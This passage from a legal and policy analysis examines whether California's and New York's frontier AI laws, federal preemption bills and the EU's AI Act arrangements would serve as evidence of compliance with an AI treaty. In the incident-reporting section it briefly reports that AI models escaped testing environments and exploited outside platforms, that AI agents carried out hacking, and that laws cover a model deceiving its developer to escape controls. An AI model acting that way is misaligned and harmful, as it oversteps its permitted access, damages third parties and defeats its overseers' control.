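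New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of their share of the office's costs. In practice the rule works as a register, because the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts. A company that ignores it faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus what it owes. The annual penalty is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of even the smallest company the rule covers. The register would still help a treaty body, because the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

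For the duty to prohibit, then, the United States would have to rely on criminal law, such as the 1998 chemical weapons Act.

### Whether anyone supervises the developers

On the duty to supervise, both states do fairly well at obtaining information. Large developers must send risk summaries, normally every three months, about their internal use of models, so the summaries cover models that the public cannot yet test. New York's office can also consider further reporting requirements without going back to the legislature.

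Neither statute gives an official the power to delay a release or shut a model down. California's government wants to change this. On 18 November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state-set baseline standards, mandatory independent testing, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. None of these is law. The legislature has passed two bills about auditors, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither requires a developer to be audited.

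The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act on its own over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but said it was confident it had complied.

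Whoever was right, the dispute exposes a weakness in SB 53. The law improves on voluntary commitments by making a company's promises legally binding, but the company still writes those promises and can change them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A treaty body would have to read each company's framework, and every revision, to learn what California was actually enforcing.

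California has since sued OpenAI over incidents involving its AI agents. In late September, the California Attorney General's Office demanded information from the company as part of an inquiry into an incident at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state filed the suit in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) also reports an accusation that the company stonewalled state investigators.

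California's suit against OpenAI is good evidence that state officials will confront a leading developer, but weaker evidence that they enforce SB 53. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) highlights the public nuisance claim, which is old and general and which California could bring without any AI statute. A treaty body would need to check how much of the case depends on SB 53 before counting it as enforcement of that law. The nuisance claim does have one advantage, because a court that finds a public nuisance can order the defendant to end it, whereas SB 53 provides only money penalties when a developer breaches its own framework.

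### How far the laws reach

California's law matters beyond California because so many developers are based there. According to the Governor of California (2025), the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies. That figure probably includes many companies that never train a frontier model, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California. Amazon and Microsoft are in Washington state, which has no frontier AI law.

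SB 53 does not specify what connection a developer must have with California. State courts generally presume that California statutes do not govern conduct that happens entirely elsewhere, so the state's authority is clearest when a company develops or sells models there. The US Supreme Court has allowed states considerable freedom to set conditions on sales. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers house pigs, even though most of the pork sold in California comes from other states.

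New York's law explicitly depends on where companies do business. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available to someone else, so it would cover a Seattle company with customers in Manhattan even if the company had no office there. If that company used a new model only in Seattle, the law would not apply to that model, however dangerous it was. The law also exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and a public computing consortium.

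Companies may follow the state rules more widely than they have to. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to meet the strictest common standard wherever they are, and Crowell & Moring's client alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". That reasonably describes business practice, since publishing two different safety frameworks would cost more than publishing one. But a company that follows California's rules in Seattle out of convenience can stop when they become inconvenient. Its voluntary compliance would not satisfy a treaty that requires supervision, because supervision needs a regulator who could object.

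### How an incident report would reach a treaty body

At present, information about a serious incident would travel roughly like this:

1. A developer decides whether an incident qualifies. Both laws cover loss of control, or interference with a model's weights, that kills or injures someone, as well as harm from a catastrophic risk. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.
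2. The developer reports to the state. In California, it uses a confidential portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and that authority could be a federal one.
3. State officials decide whether to pass the report on. California's may send it to "the federal government", but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. New York's may send it to "other governmental entities".
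4. Some federal agency receives it. Neither statute names one.
5. The federal government sends a report to the treaty body, under confidentiality rules that the treaty would need to supply.

The path can fail at the first step because a developer may not have to report an incident. The Governor of California's November announcement mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. If a model broke into a company's database, injured nobody and caused a few million dollars of damage, its developer might not have to report it under SB 53 unless the model had also deceived the developer. The recommendations include wider incident reporting, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also calls for California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

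California's sharing rules have another gap. They authorise officials to share incident reports and whistleblower reports, but do not mention the summaries of risks from internal use. New York's article, which includes *Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), allows the state's office to share both incident reports and those summaries. A federal official who wanted an early warning about an unreleased model might therefore get it more easily from New York.

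Confidentiality rules in both states don't stop officials from sharing these reports with the federal government. The rules exempt the reports from state public records laws, so journalists can't obtain them through records requests. Once a federal agency holds a report, federal records law governs its release instead of the state exemption. Federal law protects trade secrets and some security information, but a cautious state might want an agreement on handling before it sent anything sensitive.

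The public summaries can't give a treaty body an exact national count of incidents. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the state's first summary as due on 1 January 2027. That summary will contain anonymised, aggregated information. If California reported four incidents and New York three for the same period, the national total could be anywhere from four to seven, because one incident may trigger a report in both states. The treaty body could not remove the duplicates without the confidential records.

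SB 53 contains a provision that could shorten the path considerably. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead. California treats the developer as having complied with the state's incident reporting rules if it meets that standard, and as having violated SB 53 if it does not.

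Because guidance qualifies, a federal agency could write a voluntary reporting standard to match the treaty, and California could enforce it against developers that opted in, without new legislation from Congress. But the federal standard need not require reports to California, so the state could stop learning of incidents that developers used to report to it. New York's provision is nearly the same but better designed, because it requires developers to send the state's office a copy at the same time as they report to federal authorities. Both governments would then have the report, and each could notice if the other ignored it.

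Employees are another source of evidence. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who tell a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection does not cover disclosures to an international body.

### The limits on a state acting abroad

The Constitution leaves states little room to make foreign policy, though it does not forbid all contact with foreign governments. This may limit California's ability to report directly to the treaty body, even though California holds the records and direct reporting might seem simpler.

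Article I, section 10 bars a state from entering into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation", even if Congress approves. A state may make an "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power, but only with the consent of Congress. Courts have read this consent requirement more narrowly than its wording suggests. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a case about a boundary between two states, the Supreme Court limited it to agreements that could increase state power at the expense of federal supremacy.

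A more recent case involved California and Quebec, which had linked their markets in permits to emit greenhouse gases. The federal government sued California in 2019, arguing that the agreement was an unlawful treaty or compact and interfered in foreign affairs. A federal trial judge rejected those arguments in 2020. The federal government dropped its appeal in 2021, after a change of president, so no higher court ruled on the case.

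The Supreme Court has also struck down state laws that involved no agreement with anyone:

- In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), Oregon allowed people abroad to inherit property only if their own country met certain conditions, including that it would not confiscate the inheritance. State judges had ended up passing judgment on communist governments. The Court held that this intruded on foreign affairs, even though the federal government had said that the law's application in the case did not unduly interfere with its diplomacy.
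- In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business in Burma. Congress then passed its own sanctions and let the President adjust them. The Court ruled against Massachusetts because its law got in the way of that discretion.
- In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), California had required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families. Presidents had preferred voluntary settlements with European governments and companies. By five votes to four, the Court held that California's law conflicted with that policy.

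SB 53 as it stands would probably survive a challenge based on any of these cases. It regulates companies, treats American and foreign developers alike, and doesn't require California's officials to evaluate another government. *Garamendi* is the strongest precedent against it, because the law in that case was also a Californian disclosure requirement with consequences abroad. But the Court thought California had only a weak interest in insurance policies sold in Europe decades earlier, whereas protecting Californians from a cyberattack or an engineered disease is a much more ordinary job for a state.

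The legal risk would grow if California used the law to conduct foreign policy. Courts could rule against the state under *Zschernig* if it demanded more from developers based in countries it considered bad treaty partners, and under *Garamendi* if it published incident details that the President had agreed with other governments to keep secret.

### Whether California could report directly

Whether California could report to the treaty body depends mostly on what it sends and whether it promises to keep sending it. An official could mail the body a published framework or an annual summary, which anyone can download, and that would be hard to call an agreement, much less a treaty.

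Confidential incident reports are harder to share with an international body. The first obstacle is California's statute, which lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as possible recipients, so officials would be unwise to add an international body without an amendment. New York's phrase "other governmental entities" might cover one, but its legislators were more likely thinking of other American agencies.

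A standing arrangement would raise questions under the compact rule. If California agreed to supply quarterly reports in return for analysis from the treaty body, a court would first have to decide whether an international organisation counts as a "foreign power" under that rule. It might then approve the arrangement, by analogy with the Quebec case, if California could leave at any time and gained no new authority. The arrangement would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if the President objected, particularly if the treaty made the national government responsible for reporting.

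Congress could remove most of the doubt by authorising states to report. Even then, California's letters could not replace the national report unless the treaty allowed it, but the treaty body could compare the two. If California had reported six incidents and the federal government reported four, the treaty body would know to ask about the discrepancy.

### How much weight the laws deserve

The case for counting these laws as evidence of compliance is stronger than a quick reading of SB 53 suggests. They impose legal duties on some of the most important AI companies and create offices to receive information that those companies would often prefer to keep private. They also prohibit large developers from misleading the public about their safety practices, and few countries could show a treaty body as much. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the laws' design by arguing that AI changes too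 quickly for governments to know which detailed rules will work, so governments should first collect evidence while keeping the power to check what companies claim. A treaty body in its early years would have much the same problem, and might learn more from the information California collects than from a strict statute that nobody knew how to apply.

One objection to citing state laws as evidence of compliance is that SB 53 lets developers decide what is safe. A treaty body could fairly conclude that the United States mostly requires developers to describe how they supervise themselves. The maximum penalty for a single violation is also less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. And the federal government would be relying on laws it has tried to discourage, including through an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, which Morrison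 Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions. Other parties to the treaty could reasonably ask whether Washington was taking credit for California's work while trying to undo it.

The case against is stronger on the duty to supervise, because the illustrative treaty defines that duty as requiring someone who can order changes. California's November recommendations weaken the United States' case here, since the state with the most experience of such a law has concluded that it needs standards, outside testing and a shutdown power. If a less demanding treaty required only public safety plans and incident reports, SB 53 would be fairly good evidence of compliance for the developers it covers, and the main question would be whether the federal government could get the reports.

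## What federal preemption does to the evidence

The United States could lose SB 53 as evidence of treaty compliance even if California enforced it perfectly, because Congress or a federal court can displace it. When federal law overrides a state law, this is called preemption. How much preemption would harm the country's case before a treaty body depends mostly on what federal law puts in the state law's place, and when.

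### How a state law can fall

The simplest form is express preemption, in which Congress specifies in a statute which state laws it displaces. The federal law on medical devices, for example, bars state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court relied on that wording to reject a lawsuit over a catheter that had burst inside a patient.

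Courts can also find preemption that Congress did not spell out. Under conflict preemption, a state law is invalid if nobody could obey both it and federal law, or if it obstructs a federal purpose, as the Massachusetts restrictions on companies doing business in Burma did. Under field preemption, federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves no room for state regulation. Nuclear safety is the usual example. In 1983 the Supreme Court treated it as a federal field, but let California keep a moratorium on new reactors because the state had an economic reason for it.

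Neither conflict nor field preemption threatens SB 53 much now, because little federal law covers frontier AI. A federal decision not to regulate rarely preempts state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had declined to require propeller guards on boats, but the Supreme Court still let a widower sue an engine maker under state law. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that a Senate bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell could let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation. That seems doubtful, since the bill would have those agencies develop voluntary best practices.

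Courts can also strike down a state law when no federal statute displaces it. They read the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress as an implied limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause. The law firm Ropes & Gray considers laws that favour in-state businesses the most vulnerable under this rule, and notes that most state AI laws don't favour them. Since the Supreme Court's decision on California's pork rules, a law's effects in other states are not enough on their own to invalidate it.

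The First Amendment probably threatens disclosure laws more, because it limits the government's power to make companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. SB 53 requires more factual disclosures about a company's own safety procedures, but a developer could argue that the state is forcing it to give opinions about speculative dangers.

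Finally, the federal government can attach conditions to grants. A state that refuses them loses the money, and its law remains valid. But a state that needs the money might repeal its law or quietly stop enforcing it. Congress has wide power to set such conditions if it states them clearly and they relate to the programme. Federal agencies have less power, because they need authority from Congress.

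The legal ground for striking down a state AI law would matter to a treaty body because it determines who could restore the rules. If a court struck down SB 53 under the dormant Commerce Clause, Congress could pass the same rules itself or authorise the states to regulate. If the court relied on the First Amendment instead, an identical federal statute would probably fail too.

### The executive order and the Colorado case

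In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones. States with such laws could lose some of their money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, which pays for internet connections.

The order did not displace any state law. As Ropes & Gray explains, preemption requires a statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised, and the order is neither. The order acknowledges that there is no national framework for state laws to conflict with. President Bush had a similar problem when he told state courts to carry out the *Avena* judgment, even though that judgment was a binding international ruling. Until a court rules against a state AI law, companies must keep obeying it.

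The order therefore depended on what the agencies did next. According to Jung, they had a deadline of 11 March 2026 for most of their tasks, and only the Justice Department met its own, by creating the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January. As of 22 June:

- The Commerce Department had not published its list of onerous laws or its notice about broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not issued its statement on when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws. In April it had promised one "very soon".
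- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was waiting for the Commerce Department. Its task was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

The FTC and FCC would have trouble preempting state AI laws even if they finished their work on the issue. States have long enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC's. The FCC's express power to preempt covers obstacles to telecommunications services, and it isn't obvious that an AI model is a telecommunications service.

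The task force had more success in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to stop the state from enforcing the Colorado AI Act. About two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case against the state, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement entirely. By June, Colorado's legislators had advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected the governor to sign.

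The Colorado AI Act requires businesses that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. It is not a frontier AI law, so losing it would not have weakened the United States' position under the illustrative treaty. The case matters here because enforcement stopped so quickly, less than three weeks after xAI sued, while the statute was still on the books. A treaty body that only checked whether the statute existed would have missed the change.

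Other states might resist for longer. Jung points out that each lawsuit can challenge only one law, and that in Colorado the Justice Department relied on a private company to sue first. When the department sues alone, it must show that the state law injures the United States, which is harder without a federal standard to protect.

### The bills in Congress

Congress can preempt state AI laws, which the President could not do, and several members have proposed bills that would. The bills differ in whether they would set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which lets states require more.

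| Proposal | Status | Effect on state frontier AI laws | Federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025 | Ten-year freeze | None |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, 4 June 2026 | Three-year freeze on laws about model development | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside verification |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026, still in committee | Ceiling on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, with no end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to stop a model |
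| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text | Would override state AI laws | Duty to design against catastrophic risks, with federal power to block a release |
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Summary released 19 November 2026 | Floor | Depends on the full text |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline released 19 November 2026 | Depends on the bill text | Depends on the bill text |

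Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that Section 121 would impose a three-year ban on state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" rather than preempted, but Roll Call could not distinguish between the two terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists whistleblower protections among the federal rules the draft would create.

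Seven weeks later the two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which dropped the three-year limit and narrowed the subjects it covered. Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws on disclosure, outside audits or incident reports that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic risk. States would keep general laws that don't single out AI developers, and laws on how people use AI, child protection and the states' own purchases.

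California might argue that SB 53's obligations are not "new" under the preemption clause, because the law was in force before Congress acted. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office supports the opposite reading, since it names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the clause's targets. But courts apply the text Congress passes, and many judges give a sponsor's summary little weight. The United States might have to file a report before anyone knew which state laws were still valid.

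The Senate negotiators seem to want stronger federal powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Under the proposal, the government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

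On 19 November, Trahan released a new summary that replaces the ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption", so state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. Targeted News Service carried her office's announcement that the full text would follow, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that it had not appeared by 29 November. An outline of the SAFE AI Act came out on the same day, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An outline can't settle which state laws would survive, because that usually depends on a few words in the final clause.

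Any of these proposals that Congress has not passed by January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, because unfinished bills expire when a new Congress begins. Democrats will have a majority in the new House, which probably makes a federal floor more likely than it was in July. However, the Senate draft would still preempt state laws, and any bill that passes would need President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

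### A ceiling with federal duties

If the United States joined the illustrative treaty and Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, the country would lose much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as evidence of compliance, but it would gain evidence that is better in most respects.

On the duty to supervise, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, while SB 53 leaves their content largely to the developer. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison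 for up to ten years.

The emergency power applies only to a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the Secretary could not use it against a developer that was merely careless about safeguards. But the Under Secretary could tighten the minimum requirements for every large developer and order extra assessments of the largest ones. Together, these powers probably satisfy a treaty that requires a supervisor who can order changes.

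The bill would also improve reporting, because developers would report serious incidents directly to the federal government, and the office that owed the treaty body a report would have its own records. On cyberattacks, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk is also closer to the treaty than California's is, because it includes helping a person develop a cyber weapon.

The bill would hardly change how the United States meets the duty to prohibit. It does not make it a crime to help someone build a weapon with AI, so the United States would still rely on its existing criminal statutes. States could still punish people who misuse a model, and California could still bring claims like its public nuisance suit against OpenAI, because nuisance law applies to everyone.

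Even so, the United States could fall into breach under this bill, for reasons that are easy to overlook:

1. The ceiling would arrive before the duties. Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect when the President signed the bill. Large developers would then have a year to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. If courts read the ceiling to cover SB 53, California would have to stop enforcing its framework rules at once, and for up to a year nobody could enforce any.
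2. The ceiling is wider than the duties. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties begin at the same computing threshold as SB 53's. A state could not require a safety disclosure from a developer just below that threshold, and federal law would not require one either.
3. The gap could only grow. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but may not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law before the supervisor could follow them.

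The gap below the threshold might be acceptable under a treaty that covers only the most capable models, as long as computing power remains a good indicator of capability. A year without enforceable frameworks would be harder to excuse. Congress could fix that by adding a sentence to the law that keeps state laws enforceable until the matching federal rules take effect.

The ceiling may also leave room for the power California wants most, which is to order a model shut down in an emergency. Such an order isn't a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, so Section 9 doesn't clearly forbid a state from creating that power. The bill makes the Secretary's emergency orders the exclusive method for federal officials, but that provision doesn't mention state officials. A developer would surely argue that a state shutdown order conflicted with the federal scheme, and might win. California's proposal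 for mandatory independent testing would have much less chance of surviving, because the auditing clause clearly covers it.

The three-year preemption in the Great American AI Act would make California's law unenforceable without repealing it, so the state could resume enforcement when the freeze ended. By then, the staff who had read the incident reports might have left, so the treaty body would need to check whether California again had a working office to enforce the law.

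### A ceiling without federal duties

The 2025 moratorium would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years while imposing no federal safety duties on developers. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against it suggests that a similar plan has little chance of passing, but a weaker version could still result from a budget deal, or from courts striking down state laws that Congress never replaces.

If this happened after the United States joined the illustrative treaty, the country would breach its duty to supervise on the day the ceiling took effect, because no public authority would have power over the developers any more.

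After preemption, the 1998 chemical weapons Act and the similar statute on biological weapons would still count as evidence toward the duty to prohibit. Trump also signed an order in June 2026 for federal reviews of new frontier models, but Roll Call describes those reviews as voluntary. Even a thorough review is not supervision if the developer can decline it.

This would be harder to defend than the death penalty cases. In *Medellín*, the federal government wanted Texas to comply but had no legal means to compel it. Here, several states would be willing to supervise developers, and the federal government would have stopped them. A federal clause would help little, because Congress cannot plausibly claim to lack power over frontier AI after using that power to overrule the states.

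American courts probably couldn't prevent the breach. When a statute conflicts with an earlier treaty, US courts apply the statute, so a ceiling could be valid under US law and still breach the treaty. States might argue that the ceiling is an order not to legislate, which would be unconstitutional under *Murphy*. But in *Murphy* the Supreme Court approved the federal law that stops states from regulating airline prices, because it gives airlines a right to be free of such rules. Congress could probably give AI developers a similar right.

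A record based on databases would be slow to show any of this, because SB 53 would still be in California's code and a search for US frontier AI laws would return all three.

### A floor

With a federal floor, the United States could submit as evidence one statute that bound developers nationwide, along with any stricter state laws. If California then repealed SB 53, the country would lose the extra protection but still have its basic evidence. The risk of breach would depend mainly on how strict Congress made the floor.

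Suppose the federal floor only required developers to publish safety frameworks, and California alone added an official who could order changes. The treaty requires such an official for every frontier developer. Microsoft and Amazon, based in Washington state, would be subject to one only to the extent that California's law applied to them. A floor this low would leave the United States with the same gap it has now, though the gap might look smaller.

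A floor as high as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would avoid that problem. It would also close the one-year gap for existing laws, if the final text let states continue enforcing them in the meantime. Trahan's revision could therefore give a treaty body the strongest evidence of any proposal so far, but only the full text can show whether it keeps the original bill's federal duties.

The phrase "more protective" could produce years of litigation. HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, has a comparable floor, and its regulations compare state and federal law provision by provision. For AI, that might involve comparing how each law defines a large developer. California's SB 53 uses revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The July bill uses revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, both over three years. A new company that had spent $2 billion on AI and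 earned $100 million would be large under the federal test but not under California's. A company that earned $600 million a year and had spent $300 million on AI would be large only under California's, so neither law is more protective for everyone.

Until courts settle these questions, the United States should report the state provisions as additional evidence and not rely on them for anything the treaty requires.

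### The case for one national rulebook

The argument for a ceiling is usually about cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents tech companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster growth. Broadband Breakfast notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The figure also covers state AI laws in general, so it is very weak evidence of the cost of three frontier laws that are already much alike.

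Obernolte and Trahan made a better argument in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. They praised the work of California, New York and Illinois, but pointed out that the risks cross state lines. They also said a national framework should survive changes of Congress and administration. That is close to what a treaty body would want. A federal law could cover a developer in any state, and one legislature could update it when the treaty changed. Federal officials can also test a model against classified knowledge of weapons, which a state emergency office normally can't.

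A single set of federal rules would also end some confusion over who is responsible. The United States would have to account to the treaty body for every developer, and one federal office would have the power and the records to do so. Other countries could reasonably prefer that to differing state laws, even if some of those laws were stricter.

The main drawback is that the evidence would then depend on that office. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write three sets of rules. In 2026 the same department was more than three months late with a much simpler task, a list of state laws it considered onerous. Under a ceiling, a slow or unwilling department would leave the country with little other evidence of compliance. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants more AI regulation, told Roll Call that states have served as a backstop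 when Congress stalled.

The July bill keeps part of that backstop. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules, but they would have to wait if the US attorney general was already suing over the same violation. This is a sensible compromise, because companies would face one set of rules that more than one government could enforce. However, if the Commerce Department never wrote the rules, state attorneys general couldn't write them instead.

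For treaty compliance, uniformity is worth having if the federal duties are at least as strong as the state ones and take effect before the state ones end. A ceiling that meets both conditions is better than today's patchwork, and a high floor is safer still because it doesn't rely on one department. Industry would understandably dislike the floor, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's law as well as a new federal one.

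### Citing a law while asking a court to strike it down

Suppose the AI Litigation Task Force sued California over SB 53 in the same month the State Department listed the law in its report to the treaty body. No treaty body seems to have ruled on a conflict quite like this.

The United States could reasonably argue that it can cite SB 53 as evidence of compliance while challenging the law in court. Developers would have to obey SB 53 until a court blocked it, and California's conduct counts as the country's own. The Justice Department could say that California lacked the constitutional power to pass the law without denying that it is currently in effect. When Australia's government told the Human Rights Committee that it disagreed with Tasmania's law, the committee still judged the country by the law as it stood.

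Parties must perform treaties in good faith. A government that cites a subnational law as evidence of compliance this year while trying to eliminate it by next year gives the treaty body no reason to expect continued compliance, unless it shows that a federal replacement would be ready in time. If the government won its court challenge to the law without a replacement in place, the country would be in breach.

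The government's arguments in court would also matter. It could argue that supervising developers is a job for Congress and still consistently tell the treaty body that supervision is necessary. But if it told the court that SB 53's reports were useless and harmful, the treaty body could fairly ask why it should view those reports any differently.

If the State Department wrote in a treaty report that SB 53 carried out an international obligation, California's lawyers could cite the report in court. The Justice Department would then struggle to persuade a judge that the same law interfered with foreign policy. Federal lawyers might therefore want the report to leave SB 53 out, and the treaty body would miss information about American supervision that anyone can read on California's website.

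The fairest approach is for the treaty body to credit the law for the period when it was both in force and enforced, and to record the lawsuit alongside it. The treaty body should also ask whether the state has agreed to pause enforcement, because Colorado did so on the day the Justice Department joined the case, before the court had blocked anything.

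## How the EU divides proof between the AI Office and member states

When the United States joins a treaty, the treaty body deals with one party, however many US states help carry out the treaty. The European Union can join alone as one party, its 27 members can join without it, or the EU and its members can join together as 28 parties. The choice determines who owes the treaty body evidence and who is responsible if some of it is missing.

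### Who joins

EU lawyers call the EU's power to act on a subject its competence. If that competence is exclusive, as with customs duties, member states may not legislate or make treaties on the subject themselves. If it is shared, they can act until the EU does. Member states have kept some responsibilities, including national security.

The EU and its member states at first shared power over AI regulation. But in a 1971 case about a road transport agreement, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that member states may not make treaties that affect the EU's common rules. That principle is now in Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. By passing the AI Act, the EU therefore gained exclusive power to make treaties that might affect the Act. This is almost the reverse of *Missouri v. Holland*, where joining a treaty gave Congress the power to legislate.

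Many treaties cover some subjects that are the responsibility of the EU and others that are the responsibility of its members. The EU and its members usually join these treaties together, and lawyers call them mixed agreements. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is one, because the EU manages the conservation of fish stocks while its members control the navies.

Ministers from the member states approved the AI Convention for the EU alone in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), so it is not a mixed agreement, which the member states would also join. (The Council of Europe, which drafted the convention, is a separate organisation.) The ministers reasoned that the convention overlaps so much with the AI Act that the EU has exclusive competence to join it. Under Article 3 of the decision, the EU will carry out the convention "exclusively" through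 the AI Act and other relevant EU law, such as its data protection rules.

When the EU ratified the convention, it also declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies through the AI Act. The convention allowed looser measures, so on this point the EU chose to offer better evidence than it had to.

Having only one party simplifies the paperwork, but much of the conduct that the convention covers takes place in national and local offices. If a French city used AI unfairly to assess benefit claims, the EU would probably have to answer for it, even though France would not be a party and the city would not be part of the EU's own administration. In a 2005 dispute over protected food names, a World Trade Organization panel accepted the EU's explanation that national authorities act as its organs when they carry out its laws. That finding is helpful for a treaty body, but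 it concerned trade law, and another tribunal might disagree.

More immediately, some of the law the EU relies on does not apply yet. In July 2026, two months after ratifying the convention, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. These systems include software that public authorities use to assess benefit claims. If the convention took effect in April 2027, the EU would be relying on rules that did not yet apply for the first eight months. Its data protection and non-discrimination laws would cover some of that gap.

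### Twenty-seven votes

Joining alone could also reduce the EU's influence. It wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, one for each member state. The parties must agree on the voting rules by consensus within a year of the convention taking effect, so any party could block this.

Other countries have a reason to refuse the EU one vote per member state. If the convention started with the minimum of five parties and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. But with a single vote, the EU would have no more say than Norway, even though its members make up more than half of the Council of Europe.

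If the EU fails to get 27 votes, the Commission should propose that the EU empower its members to join alongside it. The Council of the European Union describes this as compatible with exclusive competence, because the EU can authorise its members to act in areas reserved to it. Members could join only after the EU adopted the Commission's proposal.

This fallback is about votes, but it would also change the evidence. Each member state that joined would itself be responsible for meeting the treaty's obligations, and could not excuse a failure by saying that the EU controls the AI Act. Germany, Austria and Belgium, which are federations, might also ask to use the federal reservation in Article 33. The treaty body could end up questioning 28 parties about the same statute.

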